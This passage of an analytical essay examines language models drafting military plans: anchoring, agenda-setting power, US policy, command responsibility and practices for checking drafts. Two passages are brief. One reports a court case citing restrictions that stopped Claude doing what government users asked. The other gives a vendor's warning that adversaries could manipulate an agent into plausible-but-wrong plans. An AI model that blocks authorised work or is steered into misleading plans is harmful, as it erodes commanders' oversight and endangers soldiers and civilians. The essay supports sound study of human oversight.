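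An officer who rejects a strike leaves things as they are, at least for the moment, and can see the harm avoided, whereas rejecting the only draft of an evacuation plan leaves the staff with no plan and less time to make one. The danger is also less obvious when nobody counted the stretchers than when a screen shows the expected civilian deaths. The caution that the Israeli participants showed may therefore be weaker in a planning room.

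In the targeting experiments, more information about the evidence closed the gap between officers' trust in people and their trust in the AI. A plan written by a language model is full of details, such as times, units and locations. The published experiments don't test whether these details also make officers more willing to trust the plan. If they do, the effect will be useful when the details are evidence officers can check, but harmful when they are only fluent writing.

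Neither study shows that people will catch a plan's faults just because they are skeptical of AI. An officer can distrust the whole draft, search it for errors and still not think of the hospital. Kahn (2025) argues more broadly in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security if nothing else changes.

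### Whether staffs really compare their options

This assumes that human staffs build real alternatives, which they often may not do. A staff that likes the airlift after ten minutes can spend the rest of its time on COA A, then add two weak options to meet the manual's requirement. One might march the residents out along the road the armed group is using, and the other might wait for a larger ship that can't arrive in time. Officers call these throwaway courses of action. The staff doesn't work on them seriously, so it doesn't call the hospital about trucks.

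Research on expert decisions helps explain this behavior. In the 1980s, the American psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents, and they seldom reported comparing options. In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, an expert instead recognizes a situation as a familiar type and thinks of a typical response. The expert then imagines carrying it out, acts on it if it seems to work, and adjusts it if it has a flaw. The expert moves on to another response only if the flaw can't be fixed.

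An experienced officer at the port might think of the helicopters first, picture the second trip, realize that a mortar on the hill would stop the flights, and add the harbor as a fallback. This is a sound way to improve COA A without comparing it with COA B. If good planners work like this, the doctrinal comparison may be partly a ritual, and replacing it with the review of a machine's draft would lose less than the manuals imply. Reviewing a draft also resembles the expert's method, since both involve imagining one plan and looking for where it fails.

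However, Klein's experts read the situation first and drew the option from their reading, while a reviewer receives the option first. In the flight-planning experiments, seeing the option first influenced how pilots and dispatchers assessed the weather. An officer who has already studied the port can test a draft against that knowledge, much as Klein describes, but one who learns about the port from the draft has less to test it against.

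Klein's fire commanders also had years of experience with similar fires, and they had to decide quickly. Few officers have planned several evacuations like this one, let alone several campaigns in the Pacific. Much of a headquarters plan is also outside any one person's experience, because different specialists handle logistics, intelligence and air operations. Recognition is therefore a better guide for a company commander under fire than for a staff with three days and an unfamiliar problem, and the staff gains more from comparing options.

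The objection about throwaway options is stronger. The pilots' results confirm that people can plan badly without suggestions. In the third case, one pilot who drew his own routes went around the storm to the east and used 24% more fuel than he would have on the reasonable western route. Another chose the same dangerous path as the computer because he picked each leg separately and never checked whether the whole route made sense.

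How much a staff loses by reviewing drafts therefore depends on what it did before. Suppose that staffs catch 60% of serious omissions when they build real alternatives and 30% when they build throwaway ones, and that officers reviewing a machine's draft catch 35%. If *r* is the share of staffs that build real alternatives, the average for human planning is

60*r* + 30(1 − *r*) = 30 + 30*r* percent

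This exceeds 35% when more than one staff in six builds real alternatives. If reviewers catch 50%, more than two-thirds of staffs would have to build them. These percentages are invented, and no published study appears to have measured the real ones.

The objection applies mainly to the comparison of options, and less to what officers learn by building one. A staff that develops COA A seriously and adds two throwaways still has to work out who gets on each helicopter, and may find the stretchers while doing so. If a model writes COA A as well, the staff loses what it would have learned from that work, along with the comparison. A poor comparison is therefore a good reason to let a model propose the second and third options, which the staff was neglecting anyway, but a much weaker reason to let it write COA A.

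## Who shapes a plan that a machine drafts

When a language model drafts a course of action, many people have made the choices that determine its content, including some who have never heard of the operation. Authorship means making those choices, as distinct from signing the order. Some people will call the model the author and others will name the commander who signs, but neither answer explains why the plan has the content it has.

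### One paragraph and the people behind it

Suppose the order for the port contains this paragraph:

> A Company guards the sports field from 0500. Helicopters lift residents from 0530 and finish by 0900. If the armed group threatens the field, the remaining residents leave by boat.

To trace it, one can ask of each person involved whether the paragraph would be different if that person had chosen differently.

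| Person | Choice | Likely effect of a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Told the staff that speed mattered most | Troops block the bridge before anyone leaves |
| Prompt writer | Told the model to keep few troops ashore | B Company also holds the hill |
| Officers who chose the reference texts | Loaded three old evacuation plans, all by air | The draft starts with the boats |
| Clerk who prepared the data | Merged the hospital's list into the main one and dropped the column for stretchers | The airlift ends at 0945 |
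| Model's developer | Chose how to train the model | Unknown |
| Planner who edited the draft | Added the last sentence after the wargame | The plan has no fallback |

The commander asked for speed, but the prompt writer turned this into a limit on troops, which the commander never mentioned. A commander who reads only the finished order won't see that step. Sometimes the prompt writer comes from outside the headquarters. Researchers wrote COA-GPT's prompt and gave the model no way to state a time, so no commander could have obtained a start time from that version.

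Reference texts can carry old decisions into a new plan. From the Green Notebook's *My Commander Is Available 24/7* (2025) proposes loading Army doctrine and a brigade's procedures, briefing formats and previous decision matrices into one shared system so that its output matches the unit's standards. This would save work, but each old matrix contains the weights an earlier commander preferred. If that commander cared most about protection, the model may favor protection in a plan for a successor who cares most about speed.

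Army doctrine itself may now include a few machine-written sentences. The U.S. Army article *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* quotes a writer who gave a tool some initial thoughts, got back three paragraphs, and used one sentence. Choosing that sentence and rejecting the rest is much closer to authorship than approving all three paragraphs would have been.

People who prepare data, as the vendor of the best tool in DASH 3 did, also make choices that look clerical but can affect users elsewhere. French and Lindsay (2022) describe a medical example in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*. Doctors at one cancer center reportedly trained IBM's Watson for Oncology on hypothetical patients. Other hospitals that used it may therefore have received that center's treatment preferences instead of conclusions from real patient data.

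The planner who edits the draft is the easiest person to identify, because software can record every change. But the number of changed words is a poor measure of authorship. A planner might rewrite every sentence for style without changing the plan, or alter the whole operation by changing "the sports field" to "the hill".

### What the developer contributes

A developer decides what text a model learns from and which answers later training rewards. These decisions can affect every draft, but the staff at the port can't see what the same model would have written after different training. Refusals are the most visible effect. In MA-Bench, for example, a content filter cut off some of the mission analyses.

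A legal dispute has made this kind of influence public. The Department of War excluded Anthropic's Claude from its supply chain after the company refused to relax contract terms against using the model for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. A divided federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion on 25 September 2026 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority held that the department had ample support for concluding that continued use of Claude in its information systems was a national security risk.

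The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing operation abroad had also left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed. The opinion describes how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution, with principles such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm.

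The appeals court accepted that a developer's ability to influence its model can be a security risk, but it was reviewing the department's judgment. It had said earlier in the case that it would not lightly override such judgments during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A federal court in California, ruling on related government actions, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and saw no genuine fear of sabotage. The appeals court's stated reasons concern refused tasks and contract terms, and include no example of a developer secretly altering a military plan.

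A staff will notice when a model refuses a request, but a tendency in the plans it drafts is harder to detect. Training that rewards avoiding harm might lead a model to favor plans with less shooting, while another company's training might lead its model to favor bolder ones. No public test appears to have measured such differences in courses of action, although models did differ in how readily they recommended escalation in the foreign policy benchmarks.

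A headquarters that replaces one company's model with another's gets a different developer's choices, and it can't inspect those much better. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, summed up the Pentagon's concern at the hearing as "The model is unpredictable." The article adds that AI models in general are opaque.

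### A brigade that kept the choices

A model can write most of an order's sentences without deciding much of its content. The best public example is an April 2026 training rotation by the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division. The brigade trained at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where visiting units fight a resident opposing force nicknamed Geronimo. Three captains on the brigade's staff described the planning in *Artificial Staff, Human Command* (Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, 2026), written for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

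The staff produced three complete brigade orders, each in about 23 hours. Army units try to follow a one-third/two-thirds rule, under which a headquarters uses no more than a third of the available time and leaves the rest to the units below it. The rule would give the headquarters 24 of the port's 72 hours, so a staff working at the brigade's pace would narrowly meet it.

About twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer talked through a complex defense for twenty minutes, covering the terrain, routes, phase lines, positions and branches. The intelligence and fire support officers added details, and software transcribed the discussion. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool set up to follow the structure of Army orders had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade order. That left roughly ten hours of the cycle for checking and revising.

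In this case, the officers fairly clearly shaped the plan, because they had already decided the units' positions and routes when they spoke. A typist who knew the format would have produced the same positions and routes from the transcript. The tool saved the staff hours of writing.

The brigade used AI in several other steps:

- After the division's order arrived, a tool listed tasks, limits, command relationships and deadlines. The brigade then sent its battalions a warning order, a short notice that lets them start preparing.
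- A second tool drafted parts of the mission analysis, and officers checked the essential tasks, assumptions and risks.
- Once the staff had settled the plan, AI drafted timelines and other documents that officers would otherwise have had to keep consistent by hand.
- The executive officer had a tool write difficult questions for a staff meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early.

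Colonel Ryan Bell, the brigade's commander, gave reporters more detail in June (transcript in Wright, 2026, *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*). Each staff section had built its own bot using doctrine and the unit's own procedures and formats. The intelligence section's bot processed more than 25,000 drone reports in ten days. Bell said the time saved on analysis and orders let the staff wargame for a little over four hours on average. According to DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026), Bell wanted AI on the staffs, "where we could control it."

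Lajeunesse and colleagues describe a brigade that had an AI but did not ask it for courses of action. The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer built those by hand at the map. The brigade also did not use AI to set the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation, authorize fires, accept risk or sign orders.

That is a fair description of the main concept, but the boundary is less clear in the mission analysis. The officers at the map knew the situation partly from a list of tasks and limits that software had drafted. If the software left out a task and nobody noticed, it would have influenced the options without proposing any. Omissions were the most common failure in MA-Bench. Lajeunesse and colleagues say extracting the list with software was faster and less prone to error than reading by hand, but they give no figures.

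The section chiefs caught errors in the AI's output, including wrong unit designations, phase lines in the wrong order and invented names for control measures. Some calculated travel times were off by thirty to sixty minutes. At the port, where the mortar team reaches the hill an hour before the airlift ends, a sixty-minute error would make the team appear to arrive just as the last residents leave, and the staff might see no need for the harbor.

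Lajeunesse and colleagues credit training and discipline for these catches. They don't say how many errors there were, and any that the officers missed would not appear in their account. The rotation also had no comparison, such as the same staff working without AI, so we can't tell how much of the speed came from the tools. Bell says the warning order went out in under half an hour, but the captains say within one hour.

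The tools ran on connected, unclassified systems, and the captains warn that the tools might not work in a war. Still, the rotation is good evidence that a staff can have a model do much of the writing and still make the main choices itself. It provides little evidence about what happens when a staff lets the model come up with the options.

### The power of a single draft

A commander can reject any draft, but whoever writes the only proposal can still have a great deal of power over the result. Political scientists call this agenda-setting power, and Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a model of it in 1978. In their model, officials propose a level of public spending, such as a school budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If rejection would leave the schools with very little money, voters will accept a much larger budget than they want.

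The same reasoning applies to the port. Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures a plan's risk to the soldiers and residents. The commander prefers 4, because safer plans take too long, and dislikes a plan more the further it is from 4 in either direction. If the headquarters has no plan when time runs out, it will have to improvise an evacuation with a risk of 9.

A model now delivers a draft with a risk of 8. It is four points from what the commander wants, but the fallback is five points away, so the commander signs. In general, if *c* is the commander's preferred level and *f* is the fallback, the commander will accept a draft at *x* when

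|*x* − *c*| ≤ |*f* − *c*|

With *c* = 4 and *f* = 9, the commander will accept any draft within five points of 4, which includes everything from 0 to 9. Almost any draft will therefore pass, although the commander is free to reject it.

If the staff has also built an option at 5, the commander can get within one point of 4 without the machine, so a draft now has to be between 3 and 5 to be acceptable.

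| Risk of the machine's draft | Commander's choice with no other plan | Commander's choice with a staff option at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The draft | The staff option |
| 4 | The draft | The draft |
| 8 | The draft | The staff option |

The staff's option can be useful even if it isn't the best plan. In the middle row, the commander doesn't choose it, but it still limits how bad an acceptable draft can be.

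If the model is right, a draft also has more power when it arrives late. On the first day, the staff could still write a decent plan by hand if the commander rejected the draft, so the fallback might be 6 and the acceptable range 2 to 6. By the last night, the fallback is 9. The draft gets most of this power when a headquarters waits for its software and prepares no plan of its own.

Romer and Rosenthal's officials want a large budget and choose their proposal to get one. A language model can have a similar effect without any aims of its own if its drafts consistently lean the same way. If its training text describes most evacuations as airlifts and the standard prompt stresses speed, its drafts may come out near 8 every time. Commanders who have no other plan to choose from will sign them and accept more risk than they wanted, although nobody intended this.

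Human planners have habits too, but they change jobs, and a cautious planner will push plans in the opposite direction from a bold one. When twenty headquarters use the same model and similar prompts, one of the model's habits can push all twenty plans in the same direction.

The port is more complicated than this model in two ways. First, voters in a referendum can't rewrite the budget, but a commander can change a draft, for example by ordering B Company onto the hill. This weakens the drafter's power. Second, the commander may not know how risky the draft is. If a draft ignores the hill, its risk may look like a 4 when it is really an 8, and the commander will prefer it to the staff's plan, which is accurately rated a 5. In that case a second option helps only if the officers who built it learned about the hill and tell the commander.

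No published study appears to have tested this kind of agenda-setting in a military staff. The numbers here are invented, so they illustrate how the power would work but don't measure its size.

### When another draft costs almost nothing

One objection is that a language model can write another plan in seconds, while a school board may need a year to propose another budget. A commander who dislikes a draft at 8 can ask for one with less risk instead of falling back on 9.

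The objection is strong when the commander knows what to ask for. An instruction such as "Put a company on the hill before the first flight" might reduce the risk from 8 to 4 in one revision. A human staff that had spent ten hours on the airlift might resist starting again, but the software will produce as many versions as anyone requests. Easy redrafting could therefore give a commander more control over a plan than some have now.

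It helps less when the commander asks the model for another plan. If the model's tendencies put every new draft at 7, rejecting one draft only leads to another 7. The commander will then accept anything from 1 to 7, a range narrower than 0 to 9 but much wider than the 3 to 5 that the staff's option allowed.

Asking for a long list has the same limit if every option comes from the same source. Suppose the model offers ten plans with risks between 6 and 8. The closest is two points from what the commander wants, while the staff's single option was one point away. All ten may also leave out the same thing, such as the stretchers, and a commander who has never heard of them can't ask for a plan that allows for them.

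Redrafting also takes the staff's time, because officers have to reread every version in full. By the fifth version, tired officers may check only the parts they asked the model to fix.

The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether anyone in the headquarters still knows the situation independently of the drafts. Such people could become rarer. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, expect AI to allow smaller headquarters with more expertise per officer. They want the cuts to fall on the staff who produce information, leaving largely intact those who coordinate it and answer for it. They warn that a staff with too little expertise and redundancy may cope badly in combat. Such a staff might also have nobody free to build the option at 5.

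### Whether software should generate the options

French and Lindsay make the main ethical case for using AI to generate options. They argue that it could help people under stress by offering several courses of action, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, but that it should never make military decisions. A frightened or exhausted officer may see only two choices when there are more. Software could also prompt troops to question assumptions or remind them of the rules of engagement.

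French and Lindsay's main worry is automation bias. They cite a flight simulator study in which participants with an automated aid noticed 59% of the problems that the aid failed to announce, while participants without the aid noticed 97%. They therefore want software that always presents more than one course of action, because a machine that offers only one "becomes the voice of authority."

This rule makes sense, and the agenda-setting model supports part of it, since a commander with one draft and a terrible fallback has little real choice. But the rule concerns the number of options, not their source, so ten airlift plans from one language model would satisfy it. The simulator study doesn't show whether seeing several machine-made plans makes people more careful, because it tested how people monitored a system with an automated aid.

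The officers of the 101st took nearly the opposite position. They let AI draft documents and question plans but did not let it generate options, a use that AI experts and some in the military often promote, according to Breaking Defense. Lajeunesse and colleagues argue that generating options is the stage at which a headquarters decides what is decisive, where to concentrate its forces and what the reserve will do. A staff that receives those decisions in a draft has given up much of its work, even if it checks every sentence.

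Bell left AI out of this stage for a more practical reason, the models' poor grasp of three-dimensional space. That weakness may disappear if a later model handles terrain better or gets the information from a good map tool. The captains' argument would still apply to a model that made no mistakes about terrain, because it concerns who should decide how much risk to take.

But the captains leave some room for machine authorship. They want brigades to prohibit it "without explicit human validation" for the commander's intent, the decisive operation and products that need a commander's approval. Read literally, this would let a machine write any of them as long as a person validated the result. How much a person shapes the plan then depends largely on whether validation means reading the draft or redoing part of the work.

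In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Major Vincenzo Gallitelli of the Italian Army objects mainly to how COA-GPT measures the quality of a plan. Gallitelli compares the system's casualty scores with the body count that the United States used to measure progress in Vietnam under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. Units inflated their counts of enemy dead, and the figures were a poor indication of whether the enemy would give up. According to a later study that Gallitelli cites, only 2% of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure.

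COA-GPT's scores omit civilian harm, the enemy's will to fight and the long-term consequences of a battle. Gallitelli argues that they also leave out what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction, the many small things that go wrong in war.

These are real faults in the scores, but the comparison with Vietnam goes somewhat too far. In the published experiment, the researchers used the scores only to compare finished plans, and the language model didn't search for the plan with the highest score. The body count problem would arise if a headquarters ranked options by those scores or a developer trained a model to raise them. Whoever designed the score would then be shaping the plan, much as an officer does by setting the weights in a decision matrix.

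Gallitelli is open to machine-made options. A human staff can usually develop two or three, but Gallitelli expects a system like COA-GPT to produce dozens that differ in maneuver and risk. The published test didn't measure that variety. Gallitelli would like a later version to give probabilities and ranges of risk instead of fixed scores, so that a commander could at least see that a draft scored 4 might turn out to be an 8.

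Gallitelli also sees an advantage in putting doctrine in the prompt, because it standardizes the plans and makes their quality depend less on individual planners. This could greatly help a staff of beginners, but it also gives whoever selects the doctrine influence over every plan. Changing one sentence of doctrine in COA-GPT's prompt could affect every headquarters that used the system.

Officers can combine French and Lindsay's proposal with the brigade's practice by building one option by hand and having a model propose others. If the staff's option scores 5 and lower is better, the commander can ignore a machine's draft that scores 8 and accept one that scores 4. The extra draft does no harm as long as the commander can tell which option is better, and the officers who built the staff's option are most likely to know.

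## Rules and staff practices for approving machine-drafted plans

No published US rule appears to require a staff to build its own option before the commander approves a machine's draft. The existing rules mostly cover weapons, software testing, and who is responsible for the result. Each headquarters largely decides how its officers check a draft.

### What US policy covers

The best-known US policy on military AI is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, which must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems," so it doesn't apply to a program that only drafts courses of action for staff to read. It could apply to software that also sends targets to weapons.

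The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the directive's last update to January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In late July, Tan (2026) still treated the revision as pending in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued the new text.

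A revised directive could cover more systems. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would prevent friendly fire involving autonomous weapons and systems that only recommend targets. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that people still think the directive is about the drone or the missile, although the software commanding them increasingly makes the lethal decision. They would count any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon system, whether it runs in a munition or on a server.

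A planning tool would still fall outside that definition, because it doesn't engage anything. But Bondar and Mande also write that the wider scope would include any military agent whose actions can lead to killing or destruction. Read literally, that could include a model whose draft sends B Company to the hill.

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes broader rules in a defense bill that a Senate committee approved in June. The bill's provisions on military AI stress human judgment and ultimate human responsibility. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the text doesn't specify what that judgment would look like. A commander who skims a draft for five minutes and one who reworks half of it could both claim to have exercised it. The international talks that governments agreed to in Geneva in November 2026, which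 The Science Diplomat reported, concern autonomous weapons, not planning software.

Planning software does come under more general rules. In the June memorandum, the White House required all AI that national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and ordered a policy to govern its use. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) reports that the company must also follow the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines, which include worksheets to complete before releasing a system. These requirements apply to the product, so meeting them could show that Thunderforge works as designed, but not that an officer at the port asked about the hospital.

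Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI memorandum of 9 January 2026 puts more weight on speed. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that it set a 30-day deadline for adopting new commercial models and gave the Pentagon's chief AI office authority to open up data for these systems. Better data would help a planning tool. For example, a model can allow for stretchers only if it receives a hospital's full list. But neither provision covers how to check a draft.

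### Doctrine in the United States and allied countries

Army doctrine doesn't appear to cover machine-drafted plans yet. In their Modern War Institute article, the three captains from the 101st Airborne Division write that FM 5-0 "will eventually require a chapter" on staff processes that use AI. They argue that officers can't delegate the commander's intent or the acceptance of risk to a machine because these are what command consists of, "not because of regulatory prohibition." Scale AI wants machines to do much more, but it agrees that the Pentagon lacks the doctrine for this.

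The older principles still apply. Under ADP 5-0, planning is "commander driven and staff supported", and under the joint manual, commanders own the process. Neither principle specifies how much of the staff's support can come from a model.

Japan's Ministry of Defense published its first basic policy on AI in July 2024, which covers uses such as helping commanders make decisions. The ministry requires human involvement because it regards AI as an aid to human judgment. The policy would cover a model that drafts courses of action, but it doesn't specify what the humans have to do. Formal Australian doctrine doesn't yet provide procedures for AI targeting either, so an article in The Cove, an Australian Army journal, offers five drafts for units to develop.

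### Responsibility for a plan that nobody on the staff built

By long-standing US military custom, commanders answer for everything their command does or fails to do, including work they never saw. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the June memorandum leaves accountability for military AI with the chain of command instead of outside regulators. The memorandum's sentence on commanders' accountability concerns only civil liberties, privacy and unlawful surveillance, so a commander's duty to answer for a bad plan comes from holding command rather than from that sentence.

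If an airlift leaves forty patients behind because nobody counted the stretchers, an inquiry may blame the commander, who may lose their job even if the mistake wasn't a crime.

In criminal law, "command responsibility" usually means that a commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that the commander knew about or should have known about. This doctrine fits software poorly, because a model isn't a subordinate who can commit a crime. But a commander who orders an unlawful attack is directly responsible for that order, whoever or whatever drafted it. The difficult cases are those in which the commander didn't realize what the order would do.

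Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to check that the targets are military, and to take precautions to limit harm to civilians. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts many of the same duties. Several people carry these duties when officers write a plan, but if a model writes it, the duties arguably fall on the officers who used the model and the one who approves the plan.

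A US tribunal at Nuremberg considered a similar division of labor in the High Command trial of 1948. It held that field commanders who passed on an order from above were criminally responsible if the order was criminal on its face or they knew it was criminal. Otherwise they could presume that someone had checked its legality. A commander has no such reason to trust a model's draft, because no lawyer has reviewed it unless the headquarters arranged a review. The tribunal also held that a staff officer who turned a criminal idea into a military order could be guilty, but if a model writes the order, there may be no such officer.

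Suppose a model's draft plan for a port tells a ship to shell a hill as soon as a mortar team appears, but leaves out an intelligence report that mentions families sheltering there. The law generally judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them, so an officer who approved the plan without opening the report can't simply blame the model for the omission. But a prosecutor would usually have to prove more than carelessness. The officer could therefore be responsible for the deaths without being guilty of a crime, so checking the plan well before signing it matters more than the prospect of a trial.

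### Six ways to check a draft

Headquarters can adopt better working practices without waiting for new doctrine. The table uses invented figures to show how many hours six of these practices might take at the port, where the headquarters has about 24 hours to plan.

| Practice | Weakness it addresses | Officer-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write one option by hand before seeing the machine's | Officers anchor on the draft, and the commander has no alternative | 6 (two officers, three hours each) |
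| Have a model question the staff's plan | Staffs become attached to their own plans | 2 (four officers, ten questions at three minutes each) |
| Run a second, independent generator | One model may leave the same thing out of every option | 1 |
| Complete a checklist of required judgments | An omission leaves no incorrect sentence to find | 0.5 |
| Name a validator for each product | Everyone assumes that someone else checked | 2.5 (five officers, half an hour each) |
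| Record who wrote what | Nobody can trace a choice to its source | Almost none |

Writing one option by hand takes half of the twelve hours, so a hurried staff will probably drop that step first. Yet the flight-planning study provides some of the most relevant experimental support for it. The timed essays suggest that the step makes more sense with a day to plan than with two hours, and the clinicians' trial found no clear benefit. Officers should also keep their option out of the model's prompt until the model has produced its own.

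Using a model to generate questions about a plan is less risky than using it to write the plan, because a poor question wastes only three minutes, but a poor line in an order can send a company to the wrong hill. The captains of the 101st call this their most underappreciated use of AI. For example, their executive officer got a question from the tool about the brigade's biggest vulnerability while one unit passed through another's lines. The captains don't describe a question that changed the plan, so the evidence is mainly their own judgment. Somebody also has to select the questions, because forty of them would take the four officers two hours.

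A second generator helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, so a different kind of software, or a set of documents that another officer assembled, may add more than a second language model.

To save reading time, an officer can compare only the two drafts' lists of tasks. If one draft has *a* tasks, the other has *b*, and *c* appear in both, a standard estimate of the total number of tasks is

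*N* = *ab* / *c*

Biologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. With 20 tasks in one draft, 18 in the other and 15 in both, *N* is 24. The drafts contain 23 different tasks, so both have probably missed about one. But the formula assumes that each draft's omissions are independent. If the drafts share 17 tasks because the models are similar, *N* is about 21, the same as the number already found, and the list looks complete. An estimate that matches the number found is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing, though a higher estimate is still a useful warning.

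A checklist makes officers look for what the draft lacks. In MA-Bench, models did worst on the information a commander needs before deciding, so a checklist might require an officer to write down what the commander still doesn't know, which assumptions nobody has checked, and what would make the force switch to the boats. The officer has to answer from knowledge of the situation, because answers copied from the draft wouldn't show what it lacks.

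Studies of checklists in surgery have had mixed results. Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals introduced a surgical safety checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant improvement when hospitals across Ontario adopted such checklists. These results do not transfer directly to military planning, but they suggest that a staff could complete a checklist without getting the benefit.

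Naming validators makes one officer responsible for each kind of product, such as the timeline or the intelligence annex. The section chiefs' checks caught errors in the 101st, but a validator can sign without checking much. Redoing a small part of the work is better evidence of a check than a signature. At the port, a logistics officer could recalculate the number of helicopter trips from the hospital's original list in perhaps ten minutes, and would find the stretchers.

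Recording who wrote what is easy because software can automatically save the prompts, source files, drafts and edits. The record would let the commander see that the limit on troops ashore came from the person who wrote the prompt. After a failure, it would also help an inquiry establish what the approving officer had seen. It should show what the system did, not just the model's explanation, because Scale AI warns that a convincing rationale can hide an error or manipulation. No published test appears to show that such records improve plans.

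### The brigade officers' recommendations

The captains make four recommendations to other brigades:

- Use AI heavily to read incoming orders, draft the mission analysis, turn spoken plans into written ones, produce orders and question plans.
- Prohibit it from writing the commander's intent, the decisive operation or anything that needs a commander's approval without explicit human validation. Put these limits in the unit's standing procedures before an operation tests them.
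- Establish one authoritative version of each product, version control and named validators before adopting the tools.
- Assume that the network will fail, find out which tools still work, and rehearse planning without them.

The first recommendation needs care because it includes the mission analysis, where models often leave things out. A checklist would help most there.

The captains insist that a brigade without these controls is worse off with AI than without it. One rotation can't establish that, but it is plausible because software can produce new versions of a plan faster than a staff can withdraw old ones. For example, the helicopter crews might follow a timetable that starts at 0530 while the company at the sports field follows one that starts at 0630.

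Besides preparing a staff for a lost connection, the fourth recommendation makes it easier for a commander to reject a bad draft, because the staff can still plan by hand. Rehearsals also give officers practice in work that they would otherwise only review. The captains don't estimate how much training time the rehearsals would take.

### Scale AI's case for supervising the process

Scale AI wants commanders to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", supervising the process instead of approving each action. Agents would make the first attempt at interpreting the situation and proposing options, while people "set intent, apply judgment, and own the risk." Scale AI is a vendor and would profit if headquarters relied more on systems like Thunderforge.

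Some of Scale's complaints about current planning are fair. By its account, theater plans can take up to two years and small changes can take months. Detailed simulation requires specialists and is often the first thing staffs drop in a crisis. Agents that ran simulations themselves could help keep a plan current. No officer could read thousands of simulated variations, so people would have to supervise by reviewing samples and summaries. Commanders already do something similar when they trust a logistics officer's fuel calculations.

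Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, argue that supervision, as opposed to manually reviewing every packet of data, would turn the commander from a data processor into a strategist. But commanders already leave that review to their staff, so the bigger change would be for staff officers, who would no longer work through the details on the commander's behalf.

Speed is also a weaker argument in planning than in air defense. Scale cites missiles and drone swarms that arrive faster than people can react, but the staff at the port has 72 hours. It recommends matching the degree of human control to the mission, with more autonomy for actions that are urgent, tightly limited or largely reversible. It expects urban operations and steps that could escalate a conflict to need direct human decisions. By that standard, an evacuation through a town near a forbidden border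 needs close human control, while a refueling schedule may not.

Scale also acknowledges that standard measures of AI reliability are immature. It warns that an enemy could manipulate an agent into producing "plausible-but-wrong courses of action" that people approve under time pressure. A commander who sees only the finished options would be less likely to notice.

An example from Scale's paper suggests how a headquarters could decide when to relax its checks. In 2020 the Pentagon's Joint AI Center tested software that watched security cameras for intruders. The software did at least as well as people in bright daylight and full darkness, but much worse at dawn and dusk. The center advised that bases could halve the number of guards by day and at night, but that at dawn, at dusk and in bad weather they should use as many guards as possible and perhaps switch the software off.

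Planning staffs don't yet have guidance of this kind. MA-Bench is a start, but even on constraints and restraints, where the models did best, they missed enough that the staff at the port would still have to check whether the draft mentions the border.
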